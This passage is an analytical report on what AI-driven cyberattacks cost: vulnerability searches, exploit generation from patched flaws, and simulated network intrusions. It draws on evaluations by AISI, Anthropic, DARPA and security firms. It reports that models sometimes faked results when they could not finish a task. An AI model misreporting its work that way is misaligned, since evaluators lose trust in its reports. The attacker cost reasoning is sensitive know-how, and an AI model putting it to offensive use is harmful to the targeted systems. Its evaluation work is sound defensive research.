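The range runs all used the same number of tokens, so their costs differ because of the price and mix of tokens. The cost of a solved task also depends on how many tokens the model needed. V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on the range but only about 45 times cheaper per solved task. If the models' relative prices per token were the same in both tests, V4-Pro used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Opus 4.5 to solve a task, and GLM-5.2 used about a quarter fewer than Opus 4.6. These estimates are weak because AISI does not give the token counts and the share of cached input was probably different on the shorter tasks.

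AISI based its figures on the model developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open-weight models through other providers, so it warns that the real computing costs may vary. Any company can host an open-weight model and set its own price, and attackers with suitable hardware can run one themselves, so no single price list covers every case.

Kassianik and colleagues' results on the Cybench exercises show how much a cost estimate can depend on the method. They averaged three providers' prices for each open-weight model and included the cost of failed runs. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $3.78 per solved exercise, compared with $3.18 for Claude Opus 4.8, whereas in AISI's comparison V4-Pro was far cheaper than Opus 4.5. The results differ partly because AISI included only tasks that V4-Pro always solved, while on Cybench it succeeded in 43.9% of runs. V4-Pro also had a lower spending limit on Cybench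 than Opus 4.8, $0.75 per run instead of $2.10, which may have stopped some runs that would have succeeded.

A model with cheap tokens can also lose its price advantage by using more of them. In the same study, DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per run, while GPT-5.5 averaged 21. Flash cost $1.45 per solved exercise and GPT-5.5 cost $1.16. An attacker who chose a model only by its price per token could therefore pay more for each success.

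### What the bill leaves out

An API bill covers the model's work and little else. A fuller estimate of what an attacker spends per success is

F / N + (C + H) / p

As before, C is the API cost of a run and p is its chance of success. F is the one-off cost of building the harness and other tools, N is the number of successes that share that cost, and H is everything else the attacker pays for each run, such as human attention and servers. If F is $10,000, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each success for an attacker who achieves ten, but only $10 for one who achieves a thousand. The cryptographic challenge in the last section had an expected API cost of $224 per success, so the tools would cost the first attacker over four times as much per success as the model.

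The cost of a run leaves out the work of building the harness, which evaluators do before the tests begin. Attackers can often start with free software, as the operator of the Cairn agents did, and then improve it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an attacker could gain from such improvements on a small budget. The researchers, led from Princeton University, used an older open-weight model on exercises from a high-school competition. With eight hours on an H100, an AI chip, they raised the agent's success rate from 58% to more than 81% for less than $36.

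This result suggests that an evaluator who tests a model in one fixed harness may underestimate what an attacker could do for a little more money. However, the exercises were easy, and the gains were largest where the attacker could keep trying from the same starting point, which a live target rarely allows. The $36 also covers only the computing, not the time of the researchers who knew what to try.

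Kassianik and colleagues separated the cost of inference, which is running the model itself, from the cost of tools that charge for each use. Every tool in the Cybench exercises was free, so the reported cost was for inference alone. They also ran a defensive test in which an agent investigates simulated attacks by searching security logs. For that test, they added half a cent for each web search, about 2.6 cents to preview an internet domain's ownership history, and $1.29 to buy the full history. Buying one full history would have used 61% of the usual $2.10 budget for a question, and tool fees made up a material part of the total cost of several runs.

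Extra money also helped less in the defensive test. When the researchers doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget per question from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. A higher limit had clearly helped the same model on Cybench. Breunig's idea of a spending contest may therefore fit the search for exploits better than the investigation of a past attack.

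A person's time can cost more than the tokens. Crosley describes a session from a report by Anthropic in which an open-weight model, GLM-5.3-Flash, worked for eight hours to turn the public details of a fix for the Chrome browser into a working exploit. The tokens would have cost $20.40 at the developer's prices. A researcher also spent 20 minutes on the work, which would have cost more than the tokens if the researcher's time cost more than about $61 an hour. Since this was a single session chosen for a report, it doesn't indicate how often such attempts fail.

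The cost of checking results depends on the task. Wei and colleagues observe that an attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit has worked, because a working exploit opens a closed system or reveals hidden information. A report that code might be vulnerable is harder to judge. Crosley cites an exercise in which AISI used models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, but AISI needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important reports from the code review. An attacker without such engineers might have to test every report and risk alerting the target each time.

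Kassianik and colleagues left out the cost of servers and storage, along with the time analysts spend reviewing the results. Hosting an agent can be very cheap for legitimate users. Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to host an agent's session, so eight hours would add $0.64 to the bill. Attackers may pay more, because they need servers and accounts that investigators cannot easily trace to them.

The price of a laboratory run leaves out the risk of being caught. According to AISI, its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent can act conspicuously without consequence. A real attacker who acts conspicuously may lose access to the target, lose their account with a closed model's seller, or go to prison. These risks are hard to price, but they could easily exceed the API bill. If an attacker believes that each run carries a 1% risk of a $100,000 loss, that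 risk adds $1,000 to the expected cost of every run, nearly twelve times the $85 that AISI reported for the model. An attacker whose government tolerates such attacks might value the same risk at almost nothing.

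## The cost of finding unknown vulnerabilities

In an exercise such as Cybench, the evaluator knows the answer in advance and can tell at once whether a run succeeded. When a model searches real software for unreported flaws, there is no known answer to check against, so someone has to decide what counts as a success. The cost per vulnerability for the same search can vary widely depending on that decision.

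Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 files of code from the Firefox browser, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's developer. The reports contained 22 accepted vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). Anthropic has not published the cost. At an illustrative total of $10,000, the search would have cost $89 per report, $455 per accepted vulnerability and $714 per high-severity vulnerability.

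The other 90 reports may not have been false alarms. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of its searches, states that all 112 reports were true positives. Both counts can be right if most of the 90 described real bugs that Mozilla did not consider security vulnerabilities. A true positive rate of 100% can therefore mean that only one report in five is a vulnerability.

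The cost per vulnerability also depends on which severities are counted. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them of high or critical severity, so the cost per severe bug was five times the cost per bug. If only patched vulnerabilities count, the cost also depends on the date. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview. The cost per patched vulnerability was then more than 100 times the cost per potential one, although it would fall as developers patched more.

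### The AI Cyber Challenge

One of the most quoted prices for finding flaws with AI is an average of about $152 per task in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven teams reached the final, and the results came out in August 2025. Their systems searched 54 million lines of code from real open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which gives the $152 figure, reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities.

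A task was not a vulnerability. The competition's manager, Andrew Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, defined the $152 as the cost of one success of any of four kinds. As Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain, a team could submit:

- a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or otherwise misbehave
- a patch
- a judgement on whether an automated warning about the code was correct
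- a bundle, which links the submissions that concern the same flaw

A team that found a flaw, patched it and linked the two submissions had completed three tasks, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gave $152 as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability.

It is also unclear how DARPA arrived at $152. According to Carney, the teams spent $359,000 in total, which would mean about 2,360 successes at $152 each. But each kind of submission earned points within a fixed range, and the scores that Zhang and colleagues report are consistent with only about 400 to 700 successes that earned points. Each would then have cost about $500 to $900. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one system generated over 1,200 proofs for a single flaw. Or it may have included only the $82,000 that the teams spent on language models,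 which would mean about 540 successes.

The cost per distinct flaw is easier to work out. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real vulnerabilities instead of 18. Adding the 54 planted ones gives 79 flaws, at about $4,500 each. One searcher would pay less, because the total includes every team's spending and the teams often found the same flaws. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19 for $39,600, or about $1,400 per vulnerability found, including the cost of patching.

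More than three quarters of the $359,000 went to cloud computing, which an API bill would not include. Teams typically used much of their computing power for fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for crashes. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the vulnerable parts of the code, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without a language model. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer could not. The cost of finding a flaw in this competition therefore includes the cost of fuzzing, which was already available to attackers and defenders.

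The $359,000 also excludes the cost of building the systems. Each finalist received $2 million to refine its system over the year before the final. For Trail of Bits, that comes to about $71,000 per vulnerability found, fifty times the cost of running the system. Later users don't have to pay this development cost because the finalists' systems are open source.

The real vulnerabilities are better evidence than the planted ones of what a search of ordinary software would find, since the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws themselves. However, most of the 15 real flaws in Java programs only made the program run out of memory. Such a flaw may let an attacker stop a service, but it would rarely be worth as much as one that gives the attacker access to the system.

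### The OpenBSD search

Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search for vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious discovery was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol behind most internet connections. Accounts of the search give two costs for this discovery, both from Carlini and colleagues. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, while the whole search of a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

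Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 cost is known only in hindsight. Anthropic asked the model to rank the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then gave each run a different file to focus on. To spend only $50, Anthropic would have had to know in advance which file contained the flaw, and the other runs were in large part a search for that file.

The $20,000 paid for all the findings, not just one flaw. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" findings to mean between 24 and 48, and get an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding. The cost per vulnerability would be higher if some findings were duplicates or unrelated to security.

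The figure relevant to misuse depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who would accept any of the findings could stop at the first and would probably spend several hundred dollars. One who needed a flaw as serious as the 27-year-old one might have to pay for most of the search. The savings from stopping early would depend on how soon they reached the right file and how reliably a run on that file finds the flaw.

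One of the thousand runs found this flaw, but most of the runs focused on other files, so the result does not mean that the model finds the flaw in 0.1% of attempts. The thousand runs are better understood as the number needed to cover a large body of code once. A bigger program would need more runs, even if the model were no worse at finding flaws.

### Two searches of FFmpeg

FFmpeg is a video-processing program that many browsers and streaming services use. Researchers have tested it heavily for years, so new flaws in it should be expensive to find. *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, by the security company depthfirst, reports that the company's agent found 21 unknown vulnerabilities for roughly $1,000, a tenth of what Anthropic had spent on FFmpeg.

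The comparison of total spending is accurate. Carlini and colleagues report that several hundred runs of Mythos Preview on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000, but they don't say how many vulnerabilities were found in total. They describe one 16-year-old flaw, which they consider hard to exploit, and mention several other important ones. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of these in version 8.1, and many more were still going through disclosure.

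The search by depthfirst was cheap, at about $48 per flaw. Anthropic's search would have cost the same per flaw if it had found about 210 flaws, and seven times as much if it had found 30. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which number is closer to the actual count. Counting only flaws with a published fix would understate Anthropic's results, because many of its findings were still confidential when it wrote about the search.

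Even two complete counts might not be comparable. depthfirst searched after Google and Anthropic, so some of the easier flaws may already have been fixed, but it may also have focused on parts of the program that the others had neglected. It lists the type of error behind each flaw but gives no severity ratings, and 21 flaws of one kind might matter less than five of another. depthfirst also sells security software, so it has an interest in reporting a low price and a high count.

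There is good evidence that the 21 flaws exist. depthfirst confirmed each one with an input that triggers it, and lists nine CVE numbers, though it gives the count as eight. The other 12 have fixes but no CVE numbers yet. The search therefore supports the conclusion that a specialist company without access to Mythos Preview could find new flaws in a heavily tested program for about $1,000 in running costs. That is important for misuse risk, but it does not show that the cost of finding a flaw fell tenfold between the two searches.

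### When checking costs more than finding

Pesoli and colleagues argue that when vulnerabilities become cheap to find, the expense moves to later stages of the work. They use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of producing, proving, prioritising and fixing security flaws. A model can flag many suspected flaws at little cost, but each one needs checking, and the real ones also need a patch, a review and a release. On this view, defenders will soon have more reports than they can use and too few people who can do that work.

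Their formula for the cost of a validated vulnerability can be reduced to three quantities. If g is the cost of generating one candidate report, v the cost of checking it, and s the share of candidates that prove to be genuine vulnerabilities, then

cost per validated vulnerability = (g + v) / s

A validated vulnerability can become more expensive even when candidate vulnerabilities become cheaper to generate. Suppose that a candidate costs $100 to generate and $175 to check, and that one in five is genuine. Each validated vulnerability then costs $1,375. If the cost of generating a candidate falls to $10, the total falls only to $925, and even if generation were free, checking would still cost $875. But if only one in ten of the $10 candidates is genuine, the total rises to $1,850.

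Pesoli and colleagues apply this reasoning to the Firefox search. They assume that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs half an hour to two hours to check each report. Checking all 112 reports would then cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability. These figures are not measurements, and the range is too wide to show that checking cost more than the model did.

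Zhang and colleagues measured the cost of producing and checking AI output, though for patches rather than for finding vulnerabilities. They gave two AI agents a proof of each of the 63 planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge and asked for a fix. The models cost $341 in total. Checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, which at $100 an hour would cost about $8,000, more than twenty times as much. The manual checks were necessary because automated tests missed many errors. One agent, Claude Code, produced patches for 53 of the flaws that passed every automated test, but reviewers found that 20 of these patches were wrong.

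AISI's search of its own research platform, which cost under £1,000 in tokens, is a useful test of the argument because AISI both paid for the search and checked the results. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the platform. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and looked mainly for faults in how the platform was set up. AISI tried three methods: asking a model to review the source code, letting an agent probe the running system, and having a security researcher direct the model step by step.

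The code review fits the argument of Pesoli and colleagues well. It was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it took the most human time. An engineer who knew the code found that many of the reported flaws were less serious than the model had reported or impossible to exploit in practice, and that some were deliberate design choices. AISI does not publish the hours, but at £100 an hour, ten hours of an engineer's time would have cost as much as all the tokens.

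The other two methods fit this pattern less well. Both found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data, and an agent that reaches the data has already done much of the checking. AISI found these results more conclusive, but it had to do more work before the search, either to build the test or to supervise the model, and human effort remained a large part of the cost. One model found the route for under £150 in tokens but, like the $50 for the OpenBSD run, that figure covers only the successful part of a larger search.

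The UK government repeated the exercise on a larger scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that teams from nine public organisations scanned their published code for a month and made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some findings were already known or covered by other protections, so each new, usable finding cost more. The Centre concluded that agents produce candidates far faster than people can validate them. However, the teams repaired all the critical weaknesses, which suggests that an organisation can manage validation and repair if it chooses what to scan and has staff to deal with the results.

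Volunteers who maintain open-source software often have no such choice. CERT-EU reports that the cURL project closed its bug bounty in January 2026, and that HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, suspended new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty in April because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the people handling them. Pesoli and colleagues note that Mozilla, which has paid staff and its own testing systems, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox the same month.

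The type of flaw also affects the cost of checking. When a program mishandles memory, software can automatically detect the resulting crash, and Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg. No comparable tool can determine whether a permission is a mistake or a deliberate choice, which is why AISI's engineers had so much to read. Even with an automatic check, Anthropic hired contractors to review reports before sending them to developers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports.

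An attacker avoids many of these costs, because exploiting a flaw doesn't require writing a patch or persuading a maintainer to accept it, and one good flaw may be enough. CERT-EU overstates this advantage when it says that attackers face no quality-control burden, because false reports cost attackers something too. Turning a genuine flaw into a working exploit costs extra. Still, the cost per accepted and repaired flaw is a better measure of the defenders' workload than of misuse. The best measure of misuse would be the cost per validated flaw serious enough to be worth exploiting, but none of these searches provides it.

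Pesoli and colleagues recommend that future studies publish the number of reports at each stage, the hours spent on checking, and the cost of failed runs. The unit costs below exclude checking hours and cover mainly computing, so they do not show which searches were most efficient.

| Target | Unit counted | Total spending | Cost per unit | Who paid | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge code, all seven teams | Successful task | $359,000 | About $152, according to DARPA | Organisers and AI companies | Organisers |
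| The same | Distinct flaw, planted or real (79) | $359,000 | About $4,500 | Organisers and AI companies | Organisers |
| The same, Trail of Bits only | Flaw found (28) | $39,600 | About $1,400 | Organisers and AI companies | Organisers |
| OpenBSD | Finding ("several dozen") | Under $20,000 | At most $417 to $833 | Anthropic | A second AI agent, then human reviewers for the most severe |
| FFmpeg, Anthropic's search | Vulnerability (no total published) | About $10,000 | Unknown | Anthropic | Automatic crash detection, then human reviewers |
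| FFmpeg, depthfirst's search | Vulnerability (21) | About $1,000 | About $48 | depthfirst | depthfirst's agent, by triggering each flaw |
| AISI's research platform | Real fault (no total published) | Under £1,000 in tokens | Unknown | AISI | AISI's engineers |
| UK government code | Finding (407) | £13,000 in tokens | About £32 | UK government | Government teams |

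## The cost of turning a known vulnerability into an exploit

Once a vendor publishes a patch, an attacker can compare the code before and after it to see what changed, instead of searching the whole program for the flaw. The attacker can then try to write an exploit before everyone has installed the patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to vulnerabilities like these, known as n-days.

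Exploiting N-days is also much easier to measure than finding unknown flaws. The evaluator knows which flaw the model should exploit and can use the patched version of the program to check the result automatically. When Xiao and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on Firefox, their grader ran each proof of concept on the old and patched versions. It counted a success only if just the old one crashed, which ruled out crashes from unrelated bugs. Since no expert has to judge the results, an evaluator can run thousands of cases. Assembling the cases used to take intensive manual work, but AI agents can now do much of it. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents one such system, CVE-Genie, which starts from a CVE entry, gathers the relevant material and tries to reproduce the vulnerability.

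*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their descriptions, at about $8.80 per success. Without the descriptions, it exploited only 7%.

### Quantro's study of 3,029 vulnerabilities

Quantro Security (2026) ran a much larger test for its report *The Economics of Vulnerability Exploitation with AI*. Its agents attempted 3,029 CVEs without human help and produced a verified proof of concept for 2,183 of them, or 72%. The median computing cost was $2.83, the median time was 11 minutes, and the median token count was 308,000. Quantro says a skilled person typically needs days or weeks, but its announcement includes no measurements of people working on the same CVEs.

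The $2.83 median is probably lower than the expected cost per success. A median is the cost of the middle case, so it would be the same whether the most expensive exploits cost $10 or $1,000 each. It also seems to leave out the 846 vulnerabilities that the agents failed to exploit, since Quantro's announcement describes it as the cost of generating a verified exploit, though Quantro does not state explicitly which runs it covers. If the successes cost $5 on average and the failures $10, the whole study would have cost about $19,400, or nearly $9 per success, while the median could still be $2.83. Almost any attacker could afford $9, so the uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion that these exploits are cheap. It matters more for judging whether next year's exploits are cheaper.

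The medians also imply a price of roughly $9 per million tokens, over ten times the $0.85 that AISI reported for its long runs with Claude Opus. The comparison is rough because the median cost and the median token count may come from different CVEs. Short runs reread less text, so they save less through cheap cached input, and Quantro may also have used more expensive models, though it did not name its models in the announcement. Quantro's figures also vary a little. In an interview summarised in Techstrong TV's *Quantro Security Reframes AI Vulnerability Exploitation*, co-founder Mehul Revankar gave the cost as about $3.05 and the time as roughly 13 minutes.

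The 72% success rate depends on which CVEs were in the set. *The $3 Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) describes them as mostly flaws in open-source software that can run in a container, an isolated environment that a computer can set up and discard automatically. The article appears to be machine-written, so its details are less certain than Quantro's own figures. If it is right, the set included few of the commercial products and network devices that companies depend on, because these are harder to obtain and run in a laboratory.

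The set was not a random sample of vulnerabilities either. Quantro counted 250 CVEs from CISA's KEV catalogue among the 2,183 that its agents exploited, so real attackers had already exploited at least 8% of the whole set. In the Google count mentioned earlier, the share was only about one in 431, or 0.2%. The two counts cover different periods, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

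Vulnerabilities that attackers have used tend to be well documented, and some have exploit code online. The announcement does not say whether the agents could look up existing exploits. If they could, the $2.83 may partly be the cost of adapting someone else's work. Many exploits are public. A VulnCheck team reviewed roughly 20,000 of them in 2025, though it rejected some (*Death by 20k PoCs*, 2026).

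According to Callahan, the harness verified each exploit by building a vulnerable copy of the program, running the exploit and checking for a predefined sign of success. The exploit also had to fail against the patched version, and a harmless input had to produce no sign of success. These checks are necessary because, as Revankar told Techstrong TV, the models sometimes faked a result when they could not complete a task.

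The outside check was not fully independent, because Loginsoft, the company that did it, was Quantro's partner in the study and had supplied vulnerability data for it. Loginsoft's analysts reviewed the method and findings, and Callahan says they verified 998 results, about a third of the set. Quantro also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It launched a vulnerability-management product in March, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Quantro Security launches with AI-powered VM.Analyst for enterprise vulnerability management* (2026), and would benefit if customers decided that EPSS and the KEV catalogue were no longer enough. But Quantro has published its method and its results for each CVE, so people with no stake in the product can check them.

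### When the agent must also find the flaw

Quantro's agents were told which vulnerability to exploit. When an agent has to find the vulnerability first, the cost of an exploit also includes the money spent searching software that has none.

Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, tested agents on packages of reusable JavaScript code. Without a description of any flaw, the agents looked for places where outside input could reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. In public benchmark packages known to contain vulnerabilities, the agents confirmed 84% of the vulnerabilities with a working exploit, compared with less than 22% for earlier tools. They also produced validated exploits for 36 of 260 recently released packages, which had an unknown number of vulnerabilities.

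If examining a package costs 10 cents and each benchmark package contains one vulnerability, a valid exploit would cost about 12 cents on the benchmark and 72 cents among the new packages, with the same agents and the same price per run. The cost for an attacker who already knows which packages are vulnerable would be closer to 12 cents, and the cost for one who doesn't would be closer to 72 cents. As in the Firefox search, the cost also depends on which reports are counted. Maintainers had so far acknowledged three of the 36 vulnerabilities that Ni and colleagues reported, which is $8.67 per acknowledged vulnerability at 10 cents a package.

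*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Wiz Research and Irregular, varied how much the agents knew about where to look. The two companies built ten websites with flaws modelled on real security failures and, as in Cybench, hid a piece of text in each for the agent to retrieve. The three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all solved the same nine of the ten challenges. With failed runs included, a success cost less than $1 on six challenges and between $1 and $10 on the other three.

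Wiz Research and Irregular list these costs next to bounties for eight of the original flaws, which add up to $92,300. That total includes $12,000 for the flaw behind the challenge that no model solved. The bounties are a poor measure of what it would cost to have people do the same work. A bounty depends on how much harm the flaw could do, and bounty hunters also need to be paid for the time they spend on searches that find nothing, whereas the agents worked on small sites that each contained a flaw. The hours an experienced tester took to solve all ten challenges beforehand would make a better comparison, but the two companies don't report them.

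The agents solved fewer challenges when they received only the address of the domain that hosted them all, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They did worse because they jumped from site to site and often failed to examine a promising one closely. Each success still cost between $1 and $10. However, the domain was full of deliberate flaws, and a real company's systems probably contain many more dead ends.

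Wiz also had an agent investigate a real case in which an attacker had broken into a customer's server and nobody knew how. The agent spent about an hour and 500 tool calls on three locations that an earlier scan had found, without success. A human investigator then searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. A management page was open to the internet and still had its default password. This is only one case, and the agents used models from 2025, but it suggests that token prices can understate an attacker's costs when the agent starts in the wrong place.

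### Prices from single sessions

Some of the lowest prices come from a single session with one model. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash used $20.40 in tokens on the Chrome exploit described earlier. AISI reported that GPT-5.5 completed a reverse-engineering task (working out what a program does without its source code) for $1.73.

Five months before the GLM-5.3-Flash session, a researcher at Hacktron used Claude Opus to build an exploit for the outdated version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. It took a week, 2.3 billion tokens and $2,283 in API costs. The researcher also spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends, which would have cost about $2,000 at $100 an hour.

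The API cost of the later Chrome session was less than a hundredth of the earlier one's. The two sessions involved different flaws, models and amounts of human help, and people tend to write about the sessions that worked, so the difference doesn't show that Chrome exploits became a hundred times cheaper in five months. The $1.73 is even less informative about the cost of an exploit, because it covered only reverse engineering, which is one part of writing one.

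### From a proof of concept to a reliable exploit

For some flaws, a proof of concept is almost an exploit. If a website runs any command that a visitor sends, a demonstration with a harmless command shows that a harmful one would work too. For errors in how a program handles memory, the proof of concept may only crash the program. To take control, the attacker has to understand how the program arranges its memory, combine several partial capabilities and get past a series of protections. *ExploitGym*, a study of whether AI agents can turn vulnerabilities into real attacks, notes that this remains difficult even for human researchers after decades of work. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned by Claude Mythos Preview's ability to both produce the partial capabilities and combine them into a complete attack.

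Xiao and colleagues measured the two stages separately. They used 18 patched flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 in the kernel of Windows, whose source code is not public. Each model had three runs at each flaw. A Firefox exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that should have been out of reach, and a Windows exploit only if it gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The table shows how many flaws the two strongest models succeeded with:

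| Model | Firefox: proof of concept | Firefox: exploit | Windows: proof of concept | Windows: exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Opus 4.8 looks only slightly weaker than Mythos Preview at producing proofs of concept, but it is much weaker at producing exploits. An indicator that counted only proofs of concept would have missed most of the difference that matters to an attacker.

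The costs are just as far apart. Mythos Preview's 18 Windows proofs of concept cost roughly $2,200 in total, or about $122 each. Its eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each. That is 16 times the cost of a proof of concept and about 700 times Quantro's median. Much of the gap between the two studies must come from the targets, since a Windows kernel exploit has to defeat far more protections than an exploit for a typical open-source web application. Both studies give the cost of exploiting a known vulnerability, but an average across the two would mean very little.

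Xiao and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that one person without specialised expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the flaws in each set, the Windows exploits alone cost $15,700, and specialists at Anthropic had built the harness. The test also does not show what a member of the public could have done at the time, because access to Mythos Preview was restricted and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards of its public models. Still, it is striking that a model could produce a Windows kernel exploit for about $2,000.

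An exploit that works in the laboratory may not work elsewhere. The Windows exploits ran on a machine with the exact vulnerable version, and they required the attacker to already have an ordinary user's access. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, not the full browser. The proofs of concept in the Node.js study demonstrate a flaw in a package, but a website that uses the package is at risk only if it passes untrusted input to the vulnerable function. A failed attempt can also crash the target.

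How reliably a model writes an exploit is also different from how reliably the exploit works. When Xiao and colleagues ran Mythos Preview 50 times on each of the 18 Firefox flaws, it produced a proof of concept every time for seven of them, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. This reliability lowers the cost of obtaining an exploit. The chance that the exploit works against a particular system depends on that system's version, settings and defences, and above all on whether its owner has installed the patch. These tests count an exploit as a success only if it fails against patched software, so their results apply only to unpatched systems.

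An attacker who is willing to break into any unpatched system can spread the cost of an exploit over many targets. Suppose an exploit costs $2,000 and works on 5% of the systems that run a certain program. An attacker who tries it on 1,000 of them would break into about 50, so the exploit would cost about $40 per break-in. An attacker who needs to get into one particular system, and doesn't know whether it is patched, has a 5% chance of success. If that system is patched, running the model again would not help.

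Attackers can also check their exploits before using them, much as evaluators do. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe an operator whose agents ran on a cheap open-weight model. The agents built their own test laboratory and wrote exploits for two recently disclosed flaws before attacking any real target.

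## The cost and difficulty of a multi-step intrusion

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one program or machine. To take over a company's network, the attacker then has to learn what else is on it, collect passwords and other credentials, and move from machine to machine. An AI agent working alone must follow a plan over hundreds of actions and recover from its own mistakes, so it may rarely finish even if it does each part well.

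### The Last Ones

The best-documented test of such an intrusion is The Last Ones, the cyber range discussed earlier. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, with a 32-step attack path. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the path. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the work of breaking in. The network is also guaranteed to contain a route to the goal, and nobody defends it.

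In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first completions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives results for the strongest US models. These were probably GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, the two leaders according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

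| Model | Reported in 2026 | Average steps, out of 32 | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Not stated | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | August | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
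| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | August | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed shows differences between models that never finish the intrusion. Neither Opus 4.6 nor GLM-5.2 finished, but Opus usually got further. Steps vary in how much work they take, and low token use on early steps is a poor guide to progress on later ones. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

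The average also combines finished and unfinished attempts. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps includes three attempts that reached 32, so the other seven averaged about 18. Kimi K3's nine unfinished attempts averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's single completion matters because it shows the model can finish, but its usual attempt got no further than that of a model released five months earlier.

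Completions are closer to what an attacker would pay for, although an attacker who only wants documents may find them before the last step. The completion rate is also very sensitive to how reliably a model performs each step. If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 96.3% of steps would finish 30% of attempts, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish 60%. Real agents can often retry a failed step, but a small improvement in reliability can still halve the expected cost of a completed attack.

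Ten attempts are too few to estimate a completion rate precisely. With three completions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and with six it runs from 26% to 88%, so the newer version of Mythos Preview might have done better by luck. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

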